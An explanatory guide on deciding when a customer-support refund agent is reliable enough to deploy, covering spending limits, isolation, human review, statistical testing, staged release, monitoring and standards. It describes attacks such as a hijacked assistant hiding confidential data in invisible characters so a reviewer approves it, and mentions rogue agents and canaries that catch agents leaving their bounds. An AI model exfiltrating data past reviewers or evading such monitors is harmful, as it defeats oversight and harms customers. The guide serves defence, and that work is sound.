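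A limit on total refunds to each customer is tighter than a limit on each refund. If no customer can receive more than $200 a month without approval, an agent can't keep paying the same person when it gets stuck in a loop, or avoid the limit by splitting a $300 refund in two. A fraudster could still open several accounts, and an honest customer with two expensive broken items would have to wait for staff approval.

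Software can also stop an agent when something looks wrong. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) adapts two standard techniques to agents. A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing, and a rate limit caps the number of calls in a given time. The support company could pause all refunds when the hourly total reaches three times its normal level. That would catch a runaway agent, but it would also delay honest customers' refunds the day after the company ships a faulty batch of kettles.

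#### Isolation

Isolation keeps an agent away from systems it doesn't need, as in Replit's plan to separate experimental databases from live ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a sandbox doesn't make an agent that analyses databases any less useful, although data can still leak through the agent's answers.

The refund agent needs access to the real payment system, but the company can isolate it from everything else, including the staff directory, the open internet and the settings that define the agent's limits.

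### How much can human approval do?

Many of these safeguards pass difficult cases to a person, which works only if that person has time to review them properly. If staff reviewed 1,000 refunds a day at two minutes each, the reviews would take about 33 hours, which is more than four full-time employees can do in a day, and the agent would save little work. If only refunds above $200 needed approval, and these made up 5% of the total, the 50 reviews would take less than two hours.

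The errors are hard to spot because they are rare. If 1% of those 50 refunds are wrong, the reviewer sees one bad request every two days and approves about 99 good ones in between. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad ones reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.2%. A reviewer who has started approving requests without reading them carefully, and catches only 20%, reduces it to 0.8%, although the company's records would show human approval for every payment.

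Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect tired or overloaded reviewers to approve unsafe actions. Narisetty and colleagues raise the same concern about CaMeL, which asks the user to approve some actions that its policy would otherwise block, and add that an attacker can try to mislead the user as well as the model. Reid and colleagues worry that groups of agents could overwhelm human oversight faster than people can intervene. None of these works measured how often reviewers approve bad actions, so deployers can't use them to estimate how many bad actions human review would catch.

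Even a careful reviewer can miss an attack. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a hijacked assistant hides confidential data in an email using characters that don't appear on the screen. The reviewer sees only a harmless message and approves it. Some actions are also hard for the reviewer to judge, such as a technical command shown to an office worker or a long email that an assistant reads aloud over the phone.

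The approval screen should take its facts from the company's records. If the agent misreads the delivery date and writes "damaged kettle, delivered nine days ago, within policy", a reviewer who sees only that summary will probably approve the refund. The reviewer has a good chance of catching the mistake if the screen shows the order, the recorded delivery date and any earlier refunds. The company could then test its reviewers by adding a few refunds it knows to be wrong to the queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many they reject.

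## How can a deployer judge whether an agent is ready?

An agent may be ready to answer questions about delivery dates long before it is ready to pay refunds. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan et al.) argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, the conditions under which the claim holds, and evidence. A supplier who calls an agent "99% accurate" has not defined failure or stated the conditions. The company with the support mailbox could test the claim that the agent pays the wrong person or the wrong amount in fewer than 0.5% of emails from this shop's customers, with refunds of up to $200.

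The company could work through these steps in order:

1. List the agent's actions and the worst outcome of each.
2. Set a limit for each action.
3. Test the agent on real cases, repeated and altered.
4. Have skilled people attack it.
5. Release it in stages.
6. Monitor it.
7. Test it again after every change to the model, instructions or tools.

### Actions, worst outcomes and limits

Engineers often begin with a failure mode and effects analysis, a list of the ways each part of a system can fail, with the causes, the warning signs and the controls. Pan and colleagues recommend a version for AI systems. For the refund agent, it might start like this (the targets are invented):

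| Action | Worst outcome | Limit in software | Target in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | A stranger sees a customer's record | Only the logged-in customer's records | No cases |
| Issue a refund | The agent pays the wrong person, or pays repeatedly | $200 per customer per month without approval | Wrong refunds below 0.5% |
| Send an email | The agent promises something false | Only to the address on file | Serious errors below 0.1% |
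| Refuse a refund | An honest customer loses her money | She can always ask for a person | Wrong refusals below 1% |
| Pass a case to staff | Staff can't keep up | None | Below 20% of cases |

Testing cannot show that a failure will never happen. Where even one failure is unacceptable, such as exposing another customer's records, the company has to rely on the limit in software. Wrong refusals are easy to leave off the list of failures because they do the company no immediate harm.

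Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends setting reliability thresholds before an agent moves from a sandbox into production. It suggests stricter thresholds for a customer-service agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant.

The company should also ask who controls the other agents its own will interact with. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A deployer can change every agent involved only in the first kind. Customers' own agents already send messages to support desks, and the company can neither test them nor switch them off, so the limits on its own agent have to hold whatever they send.

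### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the agent handles 300 test emails without a severe failure. If its true rate of severe failures is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At 1,000 emails a day, a 1% rate would mean an average of ten severe failures a day.

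For n clean runs, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and each failure raises the number:

| Severe failures found | Highest plausible rate after 300 runs | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 2.6% | about 7,800 |

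The testers have to choose the number of runs in advance. If they keep extending the test until the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds.

The runs must also be independent. Thirty emails tested ten times each make 300 runs, but an agent that always fails on split refunds will pass all 300 if none of the thirty emails involves one. If the agent handles all thirty correctly, the testers can conclude only that it fails on fewer than about 10% of such emails, however often they repeat the tests. To estimate how often the agent will fail in service, the company needs 300 different emails, drawn at random from the mail it receives.

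### Repeated and altered cases

Running an agent several times on the same task shows whether two customers with the same problem would get the same decision. In an example from Princeton, an airline agent approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two, which could leave the airline with legal liability and an angry customer.

The company could take 60 of its 300 emails and run the agent on each five times. It could then repeat the test under changed conditions, for example by rewording some requests, changing the date format in the order system and making the payment tool time out. Staff should first agree on the right outcome for every email, because Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys distort an agent's measured reliability, particularly its calibration.

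Testers can use two scoring rules from Pan and colleagues. An agent that notices it lacks information and passes the case to a person has behaved reliably, so testers should count that as a success, up to the limit on cases sent to staff. They should count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. If the agent reads 3 April as 4 March but the kettle qualifies for a refund on either date, this customer gets the right result, but the same mistake could give a later customer the wrong one. Testers will often have to infer such mistakes from the tool calls, since a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its decision.

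### Testing against attackers

Testing an agent on a random sample of emails is a poor way to judge how well it resists fraud. If one email in 10,000 has wording that makes the agent pay out wrongly, a random sample of 3,000 has only about a one in four chance of including such an email. The agent will probably pass the test, but a fraudster who knows the wording can make it fail every time.

The company can begin by assuming that an attack on the model has succeeded. A programmer replaces the model with a script that makes the worst requests it can: another customer's record, a refund of $201, a second refund on the same order, an email to an unknown address. Every request must fail. The test doesn't need thousands of runs, because ordinary software gives the same answer each time it gets the same data. The script should also try odd values, such as negative amounts and the "NaN" that passed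 Mellafe Zuvic's first check on payments.

People should then attack the complete agent, with full knowledge of its defences and enough time to adapt their attacks. They might get a week and a list of goals from the table of worst outcomes. "Nobody obtained another customer's address in 40 hours of trying" is a more useful result than a percentage because it shows how much effort an attacker needs, although it doesn't prove that the next attacker will fail.

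NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends having both people and AI systems test controls. The agencies advise using AI attackers only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. They also advise designing security to account for agents, not just outsiders, frequently finding and exploiting wrong settings. A support company can follow most of this advice too.

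### What errors cost and what checking costs

At 1,000 cases a day, a 0.5% rate of wrong refunds means five a day. If they average $80, the company loses $400 a day, or about $146,000 a year.

An employee who spends two minutes on every case would need about 33 hours a day. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is $1,000 spent to prevent at most $400 of losses. Reviewing one refund costs $1, and the review pays for itself only if

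refund amount × error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches > $1

With an error rate of 0.5% and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the break-even refund is $250, so the approval limit of $200 is slightly lower than necessary. If the error rate doubles to 1%, the break-even falls to $125. If the error rate stays at 0.5% but the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, it rises to $1,000. The company can't choose a sensible approval limit without measuring both the agent's error rate and the share of errors its reviewers catch.

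This calculation covers only money, so the company needs separate limits for leaked addresses and wrongly refused refunds. The $400 is also an estimate. If the company's only evidence were a test with no wrong refunds in 300 cases, the true loss could still be as high as $800 a day.

Staff make mistakes too, so before rejecting an agent that pays 0.5% of refunds wrongly, the company should recheck a sample of last year's refunds. If employees got 1% wrong, the agent would be an improvement on that measure, although it may make different kinds of mistakes.

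### Release in stages

Checking 3,000 test runs by hand at five minutes each would take 250 hours. A company that receives 1,000 emails a day can reduce this work by running the agent in shadow mode, where the agent proposes a decision for each email but nobody carries it out, and staff answer every email as usual. Three days produce 3,000 different real cases. Software compares the agent's proposals with the staff's decisions, and people look closely only at the disagreements. If the two differ in 5% of cases, people have 150 to check, which takes about 12 hours.

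Shadow mode misses cases in which the agent and the employee make the same mistake, so somebody should also check a sample of the agreements. It can't show how customers respond to the agent's replies either, and three quiet days in spring won't include the Christmas returns. Each later stage gives the agent a little more authority:

| Stage | What the agent does | Possible condition for moving on |
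|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Proposes decisions while staff handle every email | In 3,000 emails, no severe failure and at most eight wrong refunds |
| Approval | Acts once an employee agrees | Reviewers reject at least 80% of the wrong refunds planted in their queue |
| Small refunds | Pays up to $50 alone, on a tenth of the mail | The shadow-stage result again, over 30 days |
| Full service | Pays up to $200 alone, within the other limits | None, but monitoring continues |

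With eight or fewer wrong refunds, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. The limit is lower than 15, which is 0.5% of 3,000, because an agent with a true rate above 0.5% could easily produce 15 or fewer wrong refunds by luck.

In the small-refund stage, the agent handles 100 emails a day. At a 0.5% error rate, it would make one wrong payment of up to $50 every two days. The company would lose about $25 a day at most while learning how the agent behaves with real customers.

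The company should decide beforehand what would make it return the agent to the previous stage, because a team that has spent months on a launch is likely to find reasons to continue. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies advise starting or resuming a deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

### Monitoring

Software can compare every payment with its order each night, but people still need to read finished cases because software can't judge whether a kettle was damaged or a refusal was fair. If they read 50 random cases a day and 0.5% are wrong, they will find an error about once every four days. If the error rate jumps to 2%, they will find about one a day, and the company may need a week or more to be sure that the rate has risen. Reading more cases in the first days after a change to the system would shorten the wait.

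The agencies also suggest placing canaries, which are traps that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds. At the support desk, a canary could be a fake customer record that no real case requires, and any attempt to open it would alert staff. The agencies also want a shutdown policy for when the monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. If the agent kept paying refunds while its log was down, the company could not find the mistakes afterwards.

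The log should record the model version, the tool calls and the data each decision relied on, and the agent must not be able to edit it. The company may not discover some mistakes until someone checks the annual accounts, so it should keep the log for more than a year.

Princeton researchers propose that companies label each incident as a failure of consistency, robustness, predictability or safety and share the reports, as pilots do through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The labels would help a deployer decide what to fix. For example, an agent that issues wrong refunds on only some runs of the same email needs a different fix from one that does so whenever a customer mentions two products.

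### Testing again after a change

Evidence about an agent applies only to the configuration that the company tested. Pan and colleagues say that a change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow can invalidate earlier results, so deployers should document each change and retest whatever it affects. If the company adds a tool for ordering replacements, it should test that tool and check that the agent hasn't started offering replacements to people who want refunds.

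A new model affects everything the agent does, so the agent should go back to shadow mode. The 3,000 cases from the first round are useful for a quick comparison, but the company should add new emails. If developers adjust the instructions until the agent passes the old cases, those cases no longer show how it will handle new customers. Princeton also recommends retesting at regular intervals, because providers update their models often and a newer model isn't always more reliable. Regular tests can also catch the effects of changes that nobody announces, such as different customers or a growing store of saved notes.

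### Why should requirements rise with autonomy?

Princeton separates augmentation, in which a person approves the agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, in which the output is the final action. If a reviewer catches 80% of the refund agent's errors, the agent would have to make a fifth as many errors to serve customers equally well without review. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the agent needs to be nearly as reliable as one that works alone.

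An agent acting alone can repeat an error hundreds of times before anyone notices, which makes rollback more important. The bar for deployment should therefore depend on whether a person approves the agent's actions, how long an error can go unnoticed, and whether the company can reverse it.

The Princeton researchers expect autonomous work in critical infrastructure to require between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, and in March 2026 they wrote that no agent came close. At 1,000 tasks a day, 99.9% reliability allows one failure a day, and 99.999% allows one every 100 days. Demonstrating the higher figure would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, or 300 days of the support company's mail, and the provider would probably replace the model before the test ended. To guard against the rarest and worst failures, a deployer has to rely on limits in ordinary software and on being able to stop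 the agent.

### What do other safety-critical fields add?

Aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial control have decades of experience in deciding when a system is safe enough. Deployers can easily apply two of their practices to agents.

A deployer can set stricter requirements for failures with worse consequences. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control systems, requires more careful development and a lower probability of failure where a failure would be more dangerous. A company applies the same principle when it accepts that its agent will pass 20% of cases to staff but does not accept the agent sending any customer's record to a stranger. A deployer can also look for failures that occur when every component works as designed. ISO/PAS 21448, a specification for road vehicles, covers unsafe behavior of this kind. An agent fails in this way when it correctly applies last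 month's refund policy after the policy has changed.

Other methods need new definitions, as Pan and colleagues explain:

| Method | For a machine | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated testing | Heat or heavy use brings on failures sooner | Reworded requests, bad data and tool errors do so |
| Tracking improvement after repairs | A mechanic replaces a part | A developer retrains the model or tightens a rule |
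| Measuring exposure | Hours of use or miles driven | Hours of work, tasks or tool calls |

Retraining a model is only loosely like repairing a pump, because it is more likely to make something else worse. The model can lose an ability that nobody thought to test.

The usual calculation for backup parts, which multiplies their failure rates, can also be wrong for agents. If two independent checks each miss 1% of bad refunds, together they miss 0.01%. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the second agent misses half of what the first one missed, the two together miss 0.5%, fifty times the rate for independent checks. The company therefore has to test the two agents together to measure their combined miss rate.

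Some requirements don't transfer at all. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires deterministic behaviour, according to Princeton, and a language model generally doesn't provide that, although the payment checks around it can. Nuclear engineers' failure probabilities also describe equipment that stays much the same for years and doesn't seek out the worst case, whereas a fraudster does. Neither Princeton's framework nor the programme from Pan and colleagues has a record with agents comparable to aviation's, so a deployer should treat them as sensible ways to organise the work, not as proof that an agent that passes is safe.

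### NIST's agent standards

No US standard yet specifies what the company's refund agent has to achieve. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to support industry-written standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST promised guidelines "in the months ahead" but set no dates.

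The most useful result for a deployer so far is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October. It grew out of a February concept paper that drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A person should step in when the stakes rise, and the agent should leave a record it can't alter.

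For the refund agent, this means having its own account in the payment system. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that if an agent instead borrows an employee's login, the log may show that the account opened a file but not whether the employee or the agent did it. The tenets leave a deployer to decide how much access and approval a task needs. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the tenets, warned against "consent exhaustion".

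NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and possible countermeasures, which is open for comment until 18 December. All of this guidance is voluntary, including NIST's proposal to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to single agents and to groups of agents.

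### OWASP's list and the EU AI Act

OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list covers hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust, and rogue agents. It imposes no duties or deadlines. A company can use it to check its own list of worst outcomes for obvious gaps, but it sets no pass mark, and covering all ten risks doesn't show that an agent is safe.

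Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so a provider still has to justify a figure such as 0.5%.

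These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Companies that deploy a high-risk system will also have to follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

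An agent that only refunds kettles probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that sorts job applications would be. The shop can still be liable for its agent's mistakes under ordinary law. Princeton says the Air Canada chatbot case established that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents tell people. That is a strong claim to rest on one decision by a British Columbia tribunal, which courts elsewhere don't have to follow, but a deployer would be unwise to count on a different result.
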